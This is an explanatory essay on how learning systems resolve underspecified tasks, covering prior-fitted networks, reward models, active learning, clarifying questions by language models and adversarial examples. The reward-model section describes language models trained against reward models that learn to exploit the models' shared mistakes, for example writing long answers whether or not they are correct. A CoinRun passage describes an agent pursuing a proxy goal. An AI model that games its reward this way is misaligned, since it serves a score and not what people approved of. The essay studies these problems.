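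Suppose 90% of the training tasks are straight lines modulo 19 and 10% are rules of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, with all the rules of each type equally likely. If a task has f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, its rule must be either f(x) = x or x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, and the first is nine times as common. A network that gives probability q to f(0) = 0 and the rest to f(0) = 9 has an average log loss on these tasks of

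−0.9 log₂ q − 0.1 log₂(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = 0.9. A well-trained network will therefore say that f(0) is probably 0. If the designer had reversed the proportions, it would say 9.

The mix of training tasks, which someone still has to choose, acts as a prior. A network that minimises log loss on these tasks approximates the Bayesian prediction for whatever distribution they came from, so researchers call it a *prior-fitted network*.

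### Tables that describe nothing

*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a prior-fitted network trained only on synthetic tables to predict one column from the others. For each table, a program drew a random graph of causes and effects and fed random noise into its starting points. Each link in the graph transformed the numbers, for example with a small random neural network or a decision tree, and added more noise. The program then picked some points in the graph as columns and one as the target. It sometimes deleted or rounded values to imitate the flaws of real data.

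The network received up to 2,048 complete rows and predicted the target for 128 others. Training on around 130 million tables took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards.

One comparison tested TabPFN against standard methods on 29 real classification datasets with at most 10,000 rows, scoring the best method on each dataset 1 and the worst 0. With default settings, TabPFN averaged 0.939 and CatBoost, the strongest standard method, averaged 0.752. Four hours of tuning raised CatBoost to 0.822, while TabPFN needed 2.8 seconds per dataset. A large gap in these scores can reflect a small difference in accuracy, but a bias learned from invented tables evidently suits many real ones.

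The researchers chose the tasks. They designed the generator to cover the situations they expected in real tables, then tried random settings for it and compared the resulting networks on real datasets they had also selected. These datasets were separate from the test datasets, but they still indirectly influenced the prior. Developers are still adjusting the prior, and the synthetic data for *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) is weighted towards wide tables, grouped rows and columns with many distinct values.

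In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) changed only the synthetic tables used for training, and kept the network's design, the training method and the amount of computation fixed. They report that more realistic tables consistently improved accuracy on real data. Some of their tables included a column that closely followed the target in the rows with known answers, but followed it weakly or in reverse in the rows to predict. A network trained on such tables should learn to rely less on a single column that predicts too well. That helps if the column is a shortcut but reduces accuracy if the column is reliable, and the designers decide how often these misleading columns occur in training.

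*What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (McCarter, 2025) tests TabPFN on toy problems to see what bias it had acquired. McCarter found no evidence that the first version could recognise a repeating pattern. When two classes alternated along a line, the model's predictions moved closer to 50% as it received more cycles, whereas a person would presumably become more confident.

The second version of TabPFN did surprisingly well on a harder pattern, which was whether an odd number of ten yes-or-no inputs were "yes". Given 127 of the 1,024 possible rows, it predicted the others with over 99% accuracy. A uniform prior would give 50%. Copying the answer of the most similar known row would give about 27%, because changing one input always reverses the answer.

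According to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a model of this kind works better on a real table the more closely that table resembles those drawn from the prior. The rows to predict also need to resemble the rows with known answers. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues tested nine such models under distribution shift. In one task, the models predicted whether people in the American South would vote, using examples of people from other regions. Across three datasets, the models' scores fell by 0.003 to 0.060, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

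Loza and colleagues also conclude that pretraining on real instead of synthetic data does not make models more robust. Their comparison can't support this, because they count TabPFN's second version as trained on real data, but Hollmann and colleagues trained it on synthetic tables.

### Instructions in invented words

While TabPFN's designers wanted accurate predictions, Lake and Baroni (2023) wanted a network to combine words as people do (*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*). In their tasks, some invented words stand for coloured circles and others for operations on them. For example, if "dax" means a red circle and "dax blicket" means three red circles, then "blicket" presumably means "three times". Someone who then learns that "kiki" means a green circle should be able to work out that "kiki blicket" means three green circles.

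Twenty-five people studied 14 instructions with their correct answers, then tried to carry out ten new ones. Their answers were exactly right 80.7% of the time. Many of the mistakes followed a pattern, such as producing one circle for every word, including "blicket", which did not name a colour.

In each round of training, a program generated a new set of word meanings for the network. The target was sometimes the correct answer and sometimes a typical human mistake, in roughly the proportions that people had produced. The trained network gave the correct answer 82.4% of the time. This is close to the human rate, partly because Lake and Baroni chose the training targets to match it. When they took only the network's most probable answers, it got everything right, but it was the most systematic network from ten training runs.

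The tasks came from the researchers and the rate of mistakes came from people, and both limit what the network learned. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, point out that every training task had exactly four colour words and three operations, and that no operation could produce more than eight circles, so training could include "repeat five times" but not "repeat nine times". They found that the network struggled with rules even slightly outside the training range, and behaved inconsistently on many problems within it. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) also reports several failures to combine words correctly.

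In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks don't explain why anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". The title of Goodale and Mascarenhas's paper refers to this argument, and they object that Lake and Baroni's network wouldn't explain the link between these abilities even if it behaved perfectly. This objection matters for a theory of the mind, but a user who only wants the intended completion has more reason to worry about "nine times".

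Other researchers have applied the method to material other than invented words. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) extends it to spatial puzzles. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a network trained on many tasks could handle combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples. Like people, the network also did better when the examples came in blocks than when they were mixed. The method still requires someone to supply a suitable family of tasks.

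### Pretraining on human text

Language models get their tasks from a much broader source, text written by people. During *pretraining*, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. When a page lists some examples and then gives another, predicting that next example is a small task, and what the writer wrote is the target. Developers choose which texts to include, but nobody designs the individual tasks. If the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 is nearly always followed by 16 in the text, the model learns to continue it that way. Ebtekar and colleagues cite work arguing that language models learn from examples in their prompts in a way that resembles Bayesian inference. If so, their prior comes from the human writing they were trained on.

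Some evidence suggests that learning from human descriptions makes a model's completions more human-like. Doshi's team tested two vision networks of the same design on rearranged patches, and the one trained on captions did far better than the one trained on category labels. Captions contain far more varied human descriptions than labels do, but captioned image collections probably also contain more varied images, which may explain part of the difference.

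The coloured-grid puzzles give mixed evidence. In the 2025 tests, language models gave the intended rule for most of the grids they got right, but they gave unintended rules more often than people did. Some of these rules depended on the order of the colours' code numbers. People often write numbers in order of size, so pretraining may have made the models more likely to use such rules. If so, the models learned a human habit and applied it where people would not.

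These tests can't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the developers had trained the models further after it. Text is also an imperfect record of what people accept, because it contains mistakes that its writers would correct and leaves out many judgements that people find too obvious to write down.

### Learning from similarity judgements

Researchers can instead collect the judgements they need. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used millions of human judgements about which of three photographs is the odd one out. Someone who picks the car from a cat, a dog and a car has judged the cat and the dog to be the most similar pair.

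A vision network represents each photograph as a list of numbers, from which one can calculate a similarity s for each pair. The probability that a given pair is the most similar of the three is then

e^s / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃),

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the three similarities. If the cat and dog have similarity 2 and the other pairs have 1 and 0, the predicted probability that someone picks the car is about 67%. Training adjusts the representation to make these probabilities match people's answers.

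The photographs showed fewer than 2,000 objects, which is not much data for retraining a large network. Muttenthaler's team therefore adjusted one network, the teacher, to imitate the human answers. They then used the teacher to generate judgements about a much larger set of photographs, and trained other networks to match those judgements.

Most of the final training data therefore came from the teacher's extrapolation, which could have been wrong. To check, the researchers collected new human judgements, including broad comparisons, such as animals with vehicles, and finer ones within a category. The retrained networks agreed with people more often than the original networks. They also did better at learning new categories from few examples and on several tests with distribution shift, such as when the new photographs showed different subtypes of a category.

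This is encouraging because nobody had told the networks which features would remain reliable after the shift, so people's sense of similarity seems to contain some of that information. But a general sense of similarity doesn't determine every label. An image of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant resembles a cat in shape and an elephant in texture, and the task determines which resemblance matters.

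### Reward models

For language models, the usual human judgement is a choice between two answers to the same prompt. Developers use such choices to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r. The standard formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If A scores 2 points more than B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 88%. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, so people don't have to judge every answer.

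People's comparisons of answers don't determine how a reward model will score new answers, just as labelled images don't determine how a classifier will label new ones. Suppose every comparison is between a long correct answer and a short wrong one, and people usually prefer the correct one. One reward model gives 2 points for correctness and nothing for length, and another does the reverse. Both predict these comparisons equally well, including held-out comparisons of the same kind. But when a short correct answer is compared with a long wrong one, the first model gives the correct answer an 88% chance of being preferred, and the second gives it 12%.

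Training the language model makes this worse because it moves the model towards whatever answers score highly, including kinds that nobody compared. With the second reward model, the language model would learn to write long answers whether or not they were correct.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models on the same comparisons, varying the random seed used for pretraining or fine-tuning. The reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they often gave very different scores to the answers of a language model trained to earn high rewards. Training the language model to score well with one reward model did not reliably improve its score from another.

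Combining the scores of several reward models reduced the problem, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs, but did not remove it, because the models shared some mistakes that the language model could still exploit. Disagreement between reward models can therefore reveal some answers on which the comparisons were uninformative, but agreement doesn't show that people would approve of an answer.

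### No free lunch across problems

All these methods assume that past tasks or judgements are a guide to new ones. Ebtekar and colleagues show that this assumption can't come from the past tasks alone. Take N problems, each a function with n possible inputs and k possible outputs. Suppose a learner has seen the first m problems in full, including every correct output. The number of ways to fill in the remaining problems is

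k^((N−m)n).

If the next problem is fixed as one particular function, there are k^((N−m−1)n) ways to fill in the remaining problems. This is 1/kⁿ of the sequences that fit the past, whichever function is chosen, so every possible next problem occurs equally often among those sequences.

The proof reuses the single-problem theorem. If we number the kⁿ functions, a sequence of problems is a function from each problem's position to the number of its solution, and we can count its completions as before. For instance, there are four functions with two inputs and two possible outputs, so if the first nine of ten problems all had the same solution, four sequences would still be possible, one for each solution to the tenth.

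Ilievski and colleagues attribute people's ability to learn from few examples to common-sense priors that come from evolution and experience. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that evolution also needs a bias to start from. If the initial population in their toy model contains all functions modulo 19 equally often, only one in 19 of the creatures that survived the first three days will survive the fourth. Selection removed the creatures that were wrong on past days, without making the rest any more likely to be right on the next.

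They answer that the initial population was never uniform. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing devices, so nature produces functions such as f(x) = x more often than functions that need a complicated device. Evolution and learning can build on that start. This plausibly explains where the first bias came from, but it still relies on the assumption that the next environment will suit functions that are easy to produce, which past survival cannot prove.

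Ebtekar and colleagues argue that training on even an enormous number of synthetic tasks does not determine how a network behaves on new inputs, so its success there must come partly from its own inductive bias. TabPFN's answer for a new table, for example, depends on the network's design and on gradient descent as well as on the 130 million tables it was trained on.

In practice, tasks resemble one another, and the theorem is no reason to ignore this. If tasks are drawn independently from one source, past tasks give the same kind of guarantee about new tasks that past examples give about new examples within a task. Suppose a designer picks whichever of two learning methods had the lower average error on 100 past tasks. By the bound for finite classes, the chosen method's expected error on a new task is at most √(ln 2 / 200), or about 6 percentage points, above the better method's.

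When people set the tasks, there is good reason to expect correct answers in new tasks to resemble those in old ones, because the same people, or people with similar senses, language and purposes, decide what counts as correct in both. The resemblance may fail for a new kind of task or a different group of people.

The network trained on 90% straight lines and 10% cubics modulo 19 has learned a bias that works well for both. If a new task has the outputs 0, 0 and 10 for the inputs 4, 8 and 11, a person might guess that the rule rounds down to the nearest ten. No straight line or cubic in the network's training produces those three outputs, so training never penalised any answer the network might give for f(0) on this task.

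## Can a learner notice that the data are ambiguous and ask?

A learner that has seen the outputs 0, 0 and 10 for the inputs 4, 8 and 11 can ask for more data instead of guessing f(0). It can keep several rules that fit, find an input on which they disagree, and ask a person for the correct output. Choosing which examples to have labelled is called *active learning*. The number of labels it needs depends mainly on how many completions the learner still considers possible.

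### How many questions a learner has to ask

In the modulo-19 task with f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, suppose the only candidates are the nineteen rules x + c(x−4)(x−8)(x−11). These rules give nineteen different outputs at any unseen input, so the learner can identify the right one by asking a person for the output at a single unseen input. If the person says that f(0) is 0, then c = 0 and the rule is f(x) = x, and if the person says 9, then c = 1.

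If every function is a candidate, an answer about one input gives no information about the others. The learner then has to ask about all sixteen remaining inputs, so the person does the whole task. Requiring f(−x) = −f(x) reduces this to seven questions, one for each undetermined pair of opposite inputs.

Each answer has 19 possible values, so q answers can distinguish at most 19^q completions. A few questions are therefore enough only when something else, such as a constraint or a prior, has already ruled out most completions.

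The choice of question matters too. If one candidate is f(x) = x and the other differs from it only at 0, then of the sixteen possible questions, only the one about 0 can distinguish them.

A short list of candidates may also leave out the intended function. The first answer will then still leave exactly one of the nineteen rules, and that rule will be wrong. A second question can reveal the error. If the intended outputs are unrelated to the surviving rule, that rule will pass the second test only one time in 19.

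### Two classifiers from one set of photographs

Nobody can list all the functions a neural network might learn from photographs, so a practical method has to find a few candidates that differ in useful ways. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) proposed such a method, DivDis, in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Their running example is a set of labelled photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could label all of these photographs correctly by using either the animal or the background.

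DivDis trains one network with several *heads*, usually two. The heads share most of the network, but each has its own final layer and gives its own answer. The method also needs unlabelled photographs from the source where people will use the classifier, including some cows on sand or camels on grass. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

- each head's error on the labelled photographs;
- the *mutual information* between the heads' answers on the unlabelled photographs;
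- a penalty on any head whose overall mix of answers differs from an expected mix, such as half cows and half camels.

The mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. If p(a, b) is the share of photographs for which the first head answers a and the second answers b, it is

Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

Suppose the four combinations of animal and background are equally common among the unlabelled photographs. If both heads use the background, they always agree, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If one uses the animal and the other the background, each of the four pairs of answers occurs a quarter of the time, and the mutual information is 0. Training therefore favours heads that use different features.

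Rewarding disagreement would be less reliable, because a head that always gave the opposite of the background answer would still be using the background. Mutual information avoids this, since two heads that always disagree score 1 bit, just like two heads that always agree. The third term is there because a head that answered "cow" to everything would also score 0, as its answers would reveal nothing about the other head's.

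The second stage chooses between the heads. DivDis ranks the unlabelled photographs by how much the heads disagree, asks a person to label the top few (16 by default), and keeps the head with the most correct answers. In the example, labelling one photograph of a cow in the desert would be enough. A person can also choose without new labels, by looking at a map of the image regions each head relies on and picking the head that relies on the animal.

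Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds, after removing every training image of a water bird on land or a land bird on water. They scored each classifier by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained independently. Using labels to choose between the two independent networks raised their score only to 36.0%, so asking for labels helped little without candidates that used different features. In experiments of this kind, DivDis with four labels from the new source did better than two other methods with 128.

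The method did less well where the misleading feature was not perfectly reliable. On a collection of celebrity photographs, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, while an earlier method called JTT reached 81.1%. But JTT needed labels for every group to choose its settings, and without them its accuracy fell to 40.6%.

### What the unlabelled data have to contain

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested DivDis and D-BAT, a similar method that trains its models one after another and rewards outright disagreement between them. They joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of vehicles, so that in training a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. They varied how often the unlabelled pictures kept this pairing.

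DivDis did best when the pairing held half the time, and D-BAT when it never held. Away from these points, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. For example, if every unlabelled photograph has a cow on sand or a camel on grass, an animal head and a background head always disagree. Their mutual information is then 1 bit, so DivDis penalises the pair of heads it is supposed to find.

If the pairing also holds in every unlabelled picture, neither method can separate the two features, and labelling those pictures would not help. Someone would first have to find or make a picture of a cow on sand. That is easy enough with photographs, but the equivalent may be impossible for a rare disease or a situation that has not yet occurred.

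Benoit and colleagues also found that the design and earlier training of the network still mattered. Using the second-best choice instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. They saw no meaningful improvement from using more than two candidates. Their tests assumed that the second stage always picked the best candidate available, so when that candidate was poor, no answer from a person could have helped.

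Other methods keep several candidates without asking anyone which is right. Shamsi and colleagues, whose adjusted networks differed widely between random seeds, train several versions together, encourage them to differ and average their predictions. This improved accuracy by about 1 to 4 points on images that were damaged or otherwise unlike the training data. Averaging is useful when the candidates make different mistakes, but if one gives "cow" a probability near 100% and the other gives "camel" the same, the average is about 50% for each, and only further information about the task can settle which is right.

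### The same method for goals

A trained agent's goal can be as ambiguous as a classifier's label. Stuart Armstrong and others work on this problem under the name *concept extrapolation*. The forum sequence *Concept Extrapolation* describes it as taking a concept, feature or goal defined in a narrow training situation and extending it safely to a more general one.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a simple platform game. The agent is rewarded for reaching a coin, which in training is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward. When the researchers placed the coin at random, a normally trained agent collected it in 59.1% of levels. A program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.5%, so the trained agent was probably picking up most coins by accident. The trained agent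 ran past some coins and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

The researchers' own agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and produced two candidate reward functions, one for each goal. It could then show a person two images, each typical of a high score under one candidate, and ask which was right. The person's answer provides a single bit of information. After further training on the chosen reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels.

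A second version pursued the average of the two candidate goals without asking anyone, and it collected the coin in 65.4% of levels. This compromise works because an agent can often collect the coin on its way to the right. It would be much less useful if achieving one goal ruled out the other.

The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check the result. Both versions learned from the new levels, while the normally trained agent did not, so some of their advantage may come from practice. The 6-point difference between the two versions is better evidence that the answer helped. Still, this is one game with two obvious candidates, which a person could tell apart at a glance. An agent with a more abstract goal would first have to find a picture or description that made the difference clear.

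### Do language models recognise ambiguity?

A language model can ask its question in words. It also doesn't need separate heads to produce several candidates, because developers can run it repeatedly on the same request. But it still has to recognise that the request is ambiguous.

Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, studied this with number sequences. From a list of 197 rules, they made 57 ambiguous sequences and 140 unambiguous ones. For example, the sequence 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 under one rule and 15 under another. The prompt listed the possible rules, so a model could in principle have detected that several fitted.

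Researchers gave OpenAI's models number sequences that fitted several rules, and asked for the next number and, in a separate conversation, for the rule. The two answers matched 67% of the time for the weakest of the three main models and 82% for GPT-4. Independent choices among the valid answers would have matched about 8 to 15% of the time. Telling the models to choose at random when several rules fitted made little difference.

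The models were poor judges of this consistency. GPT-4 underestimated it and the other two overestimated it. Probabilities for possible next numbers were also available for one model, text-davinci-003, which almost always rated the other valid continuations above any invalid one. So its probabilities contained some information about the ambiguity, even though its answer was a single number. These models are now very old, but the distinction between computing an alternative and mentioning it still matters.

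More recent work looks for ambiguity by comparing samples. If a model writes ten programs for the same request and they behave differently, the request was probably unclear, and the differences suggest what to ask. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested the reverse assumption, that unclear requests make the programs differ. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on versions of MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory.

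For 50.3% to 73.0% of the altered tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs gave the same outputs on every test input. They agreed but were wrong on 23% to 55% of the altered tasks, compared with 10% to 16% of the originals.

One of the original tasks asks for the largest value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude consistently returned the largest number of either kind, but the tests expected the largest whole number. This answer was wrong in the sense that it differed from what the task-setter intended, and many people would probably have read the request as Claude did. Where the researchers' versions leave out a requirement, nobody could be sure of recovering it. The failure is that the programs were identical, so they didn't show that anything was missing.

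Drawing more samples can reveal a second interpretation only if the model sometimes produces it, and even then it may take many samples. If a model produces a second interpretation 10% of the time, ten samples will miss it with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. Being 95% confident that any other interpretation has a probability below 1% takes about 300 samples that all give the same interpretation. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for the 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $13 for ten samples per task.

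They also simulated conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever its programs differed, and another language model that had been given the intention replied. On the ambiguous tasks, this raised the share of correct programs from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% for the original wording. For 23% of the tasks, the model's first programs all agreed on a wrong answer, so it asked nothing. Other tasks went wrong despite the questions, because these came from differences between the model's own programs. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the model will ask about empty lists, and the answer can only help it choose between those two programs. DivDis has the same limitation, since it also chooses only among the candidates it has found.

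Variation between samples can mislead in the other direction too. Asked how a fair coin will land, a model may answer "heads" half the time and "tails" the other half, but no clarification would help. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, therefore measure how much uncertainty a clarification would be expected to remove. Let H be the entropy of the answer in bits, x the request and z what the user might have meant. The quantity is

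H(answer given x) − average over z of H(answer given z).

For the coin, this is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For "Who won the race?", where the user is equally likely to mean either of two races with different known winners, it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, so it is worth asking which race the user means.

This measure ranked an unclear question above a clear one 77% to 79% of the time on a set of deliberately damaged questions, and 60% to 67% of the time on a set called AmbigQA. Guessing would give 50%. Ordinary measures of total uncertainty did almost as well on the first set in some cases, but hardly better than guessing on the second. The improvement is useful, though a system that relied on this measure would still miss many ambiguous questions. The calculation also needs a list of possible intentions with their probabilities, which has to be approximated and may omit the real intention.

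### When is a question worth the interruption?

A learner that recognises an ambiguity should not always ask about it. If L is the loss from a wrong guess, p is the probability that the learner's guess is wrong, and c is the loss from asking, then asking has the lower expected loss when pL > c. If using the wrong file wastes an hour and a question takes two minutes, the learner should ask whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above one in 30. But the learner has to estimate p. If it treats ten identical programs as proof that it understood the request, it will set p close to zero and will not ask.

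In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agents handle missing information in longer tasks, such as repairing software or collecting information with several tools. They created 285 underspecified versions of tasks that models could mostly do by removing one or two pieces of information. They ran agents on each version with and without a tool for asking questions of a simulated user, a language model that had the missing information.

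The table gives results for the four models that the researchers tested on both tool-use tasks and software repairs. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Tool-use tasks: attempts with a question | Solved without and with the user | Software repairs: attempts with a question | Solved without and with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% and 74% | 81% | 69% and 91% |
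| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% and 71% | 11% | 79% and 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% and 72% | 12% | 69% and 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% and 65% | 0% | 73% and 72% |

Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the tool-use tasks, where being able to ask the user questions raised its score from 47% to 78%. It had solved all of these tasks in their original form, so asking recovered somewhat more than half of the loss.

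No single rate of asking was best for both tool use and software repair. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points on the tool-use tasks, though GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. In the software repairs, GPT-5.2's frequent questions improved its results, while Sonnet rarely asked and gained nothing.

Pu and colleagues then changed what they told Sonnet about the user. When told that the user was a busy executive to be interrupted only if necessary, Sonnet asked 124 questions over 300 attempts, and its average score for partial progress was 16.7 points higher than with no user. With the original instructions, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When told that the user was a supervisor sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The 80 extra questions added only about 2 points, which suggests that the model asked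 many of its more useful questions first.

Whether an agent notices that a request is incomplete may also depend on how the request is worded. Pu and colleagues report that vague wording such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while leaving the detail out could make the gap easier to notice. This is a problem in practice because people often write "the file" when they know which file they mean.

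These experiments tested requests with missing information, not requests with several complete interpretations. The simulated user could also always consult the original task, so every question about a missing detail had a definite answer. A real user may have left the detail out because they hadn't decided on it.

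## When is human judgement the wrong standard, or no standard at all?

How much weight a person's answer deserves depends on what makes an answer correct, which can be a fact, a convention or somebody's intention. A user who hasn't decided which file she wants can settle the question by deciding, but tomorrow's rainfall doesn't depend on anyone's decision.

### Facts, conventions and intentions

Suppose a model predicts 12 millimetres of rain for tomorrow and every forecaster expects a dry day. If 12 millimetres fall, the model was right. Likewise, a biologist's opinion may be good evidence of the shape a protein folds into, but the protein would fold the same way even if every biologist expected a different shape.

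Whether a picture shows a cup depends partly on how people use the word. English speakers set the boundary between cups and bowls, and measuring the vessel couldn't prove that boundary wrong. An individual can still make a mistake, for instance by overlooking a handle in the shadows. But if everyone who knows the word looked carefully and called the object a cup, it is hard to see how it could be a bowl.

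When the correct answer depends on what someone intended, that person's judgement counts for more than everyone else's. Suppose someone asks an assistant to delete the old drafts of a report, meaning all those before the version she sent to her editor. Nine people out of ten might reasonably take "old" to mean more than a month old, but an assistant that acted on that guess could delete the wrong files. Even her own later account of what she meant is very good evidence but not conclusive, because she may misremember.

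One can test which kind of standard applies by imagining that only people's opinions change. If everyone came to expect rain, the chance of rain would stay the same. If everyone started calling mugs bowls, "bowl" would eventually become the correct label for a picture of a mug. If the user changes her mind about the drafts, she has made a new request, but what she meant originally still determines whether the assistant carried out the old one correctly. Human judgement is fallible evidence about facts, but it is part of what makes an answer correct when the standard is a convention or an intention.

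Many tasks mix these standards. A pathologist who calls a tissue sample malignant is partly predicting how the cells will behave and partly applying a threshold her profession agreed on.

### A prediction that experts did not expect

Eye doctors look at photographs of the retina for signs of disease, but nobody had thought that a patient's sex or age was present or measurable in these images, according to *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on other people. Given photographs from a random man and a random woman, the model could tell which was which 97% of the time. It also estimated age to within 3.3 years on average.

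A panel of specialists asked to judge the model's answers would have had little basis for accepting them. The patients' records were the right standard, and they showed that the model was usually correct, even though nobody could say which features it used.

### Features that people do not perceive

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that classifiers also rely on features of ordinary photographs that people don't notice. Its evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, images altered too slightly for people to see a difference but enough to change a classifier's answer.

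Take a task with two labels, y = +1 for cats and y = −1 for dogs. A feature f gives each image x a number, and it is *useful* if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is *robustly useful* if the average of

min over allowed changes δ of y·f(x + δ)

is also positive, so that the feature still predicts the label after the most damaging change allowed. Suppose a faint pattern measures +1 in every cat picture and −1 in every dog picture, and the allowed changes can shift it by 2. The pattern predicts the label perfectly, but someone can reverse it without anyone noticing. If the shape of the ears measures +100 or −100 and the same changes shift it by 2, it is robust.

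To test whether real photographs contain such faint features, the researchers built training sets that look mislabelled. They altered each image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. A picture that everyone would call a dog might therefore be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on unaltered held-out photographs with their normal labels.

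| Training data | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. The last row is the most striking. If every dog in the training data is labelled "frog", a classifier that learned from what people see would call new dogs frogs and get almost everything wrong. The new classifier must have learned something else that also predicts the labels of ordinary photographs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% and 33.4% for the two altered sets.

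One objection is that the alterations may contain faint traces of features that people do perceive. An alteration towards "cat" could make the ears slightly more cat-like, and with random labels nothing in the data would contradict that trace. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random version. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that they designed the other version to rule this out, by having the visible features consistently point to the wrong class. This is a good reply, and it makes that version's lower figures more informative.

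Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some alterations contain no useful features. He looked for changes that would fool one network but not ten others trained separately on the same task. These changes rarely fooled a newly trained network either. He then used them to build a training set in which each class was labelled as another, such as dogs as frogs. A new classifier trained on this set labelled 71% to 76% of ordinary test images by the same scheme and only 2.5% to 2.8% correctly, so it had learned from the visible content of the images.

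Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples exploit useful features. Crawford and colleagues later measured how common each kind is by checking whether four more networks also reacted to an alteration. When each pixel value could change by at most 1/255 of its range, about 64% of the successful alterations had little effect on the other networks. When the limit was 8/255, only 0.2% did. The larger alterations, though still small, seem mostly to exploit features that many networks share.

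Researchers also disagree about what the shared features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used four methods to train networks on images meant to contain only the imperceptible features. With the least successful method, the networks kept 31% of the accuracy they reached with ordinary images, compared with 79% for images made from robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that the imperceptible features are shortcuts tied to training on labels. The results are evidence that these features can predict an image's label but reveal little else about the image.

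Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, think that some of the features are small fragments of patterns people do recognise, and so are less alien than they look. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, look instead for a cause inside the network. Networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap and a change aimed at one affects others. In small artificial tasks, this overlap was enough to make networks vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that it may be the main cause, but note that researchers have not reached a consensus.

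The experiment still shows that predicting well is different from agreeing with people. A classifier can label ordinary photographs correctly using features nobody perceives, and Ilievski and colleagues suggest that people and AI systems can work together as long as the results match human concepts, even if the process doesn't. On altered photographs, the results stop matching. A classifier that calls an altered picture of a dog a cat is wrong, however accurate it is on ordinary pictures, because the picture still shows a dog and the faint pattern was only evidence of the label. The retina model would also be wrong if someone altered a man's photograph until the model classified it as a woman's.

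### Wrong labels in benchmarks

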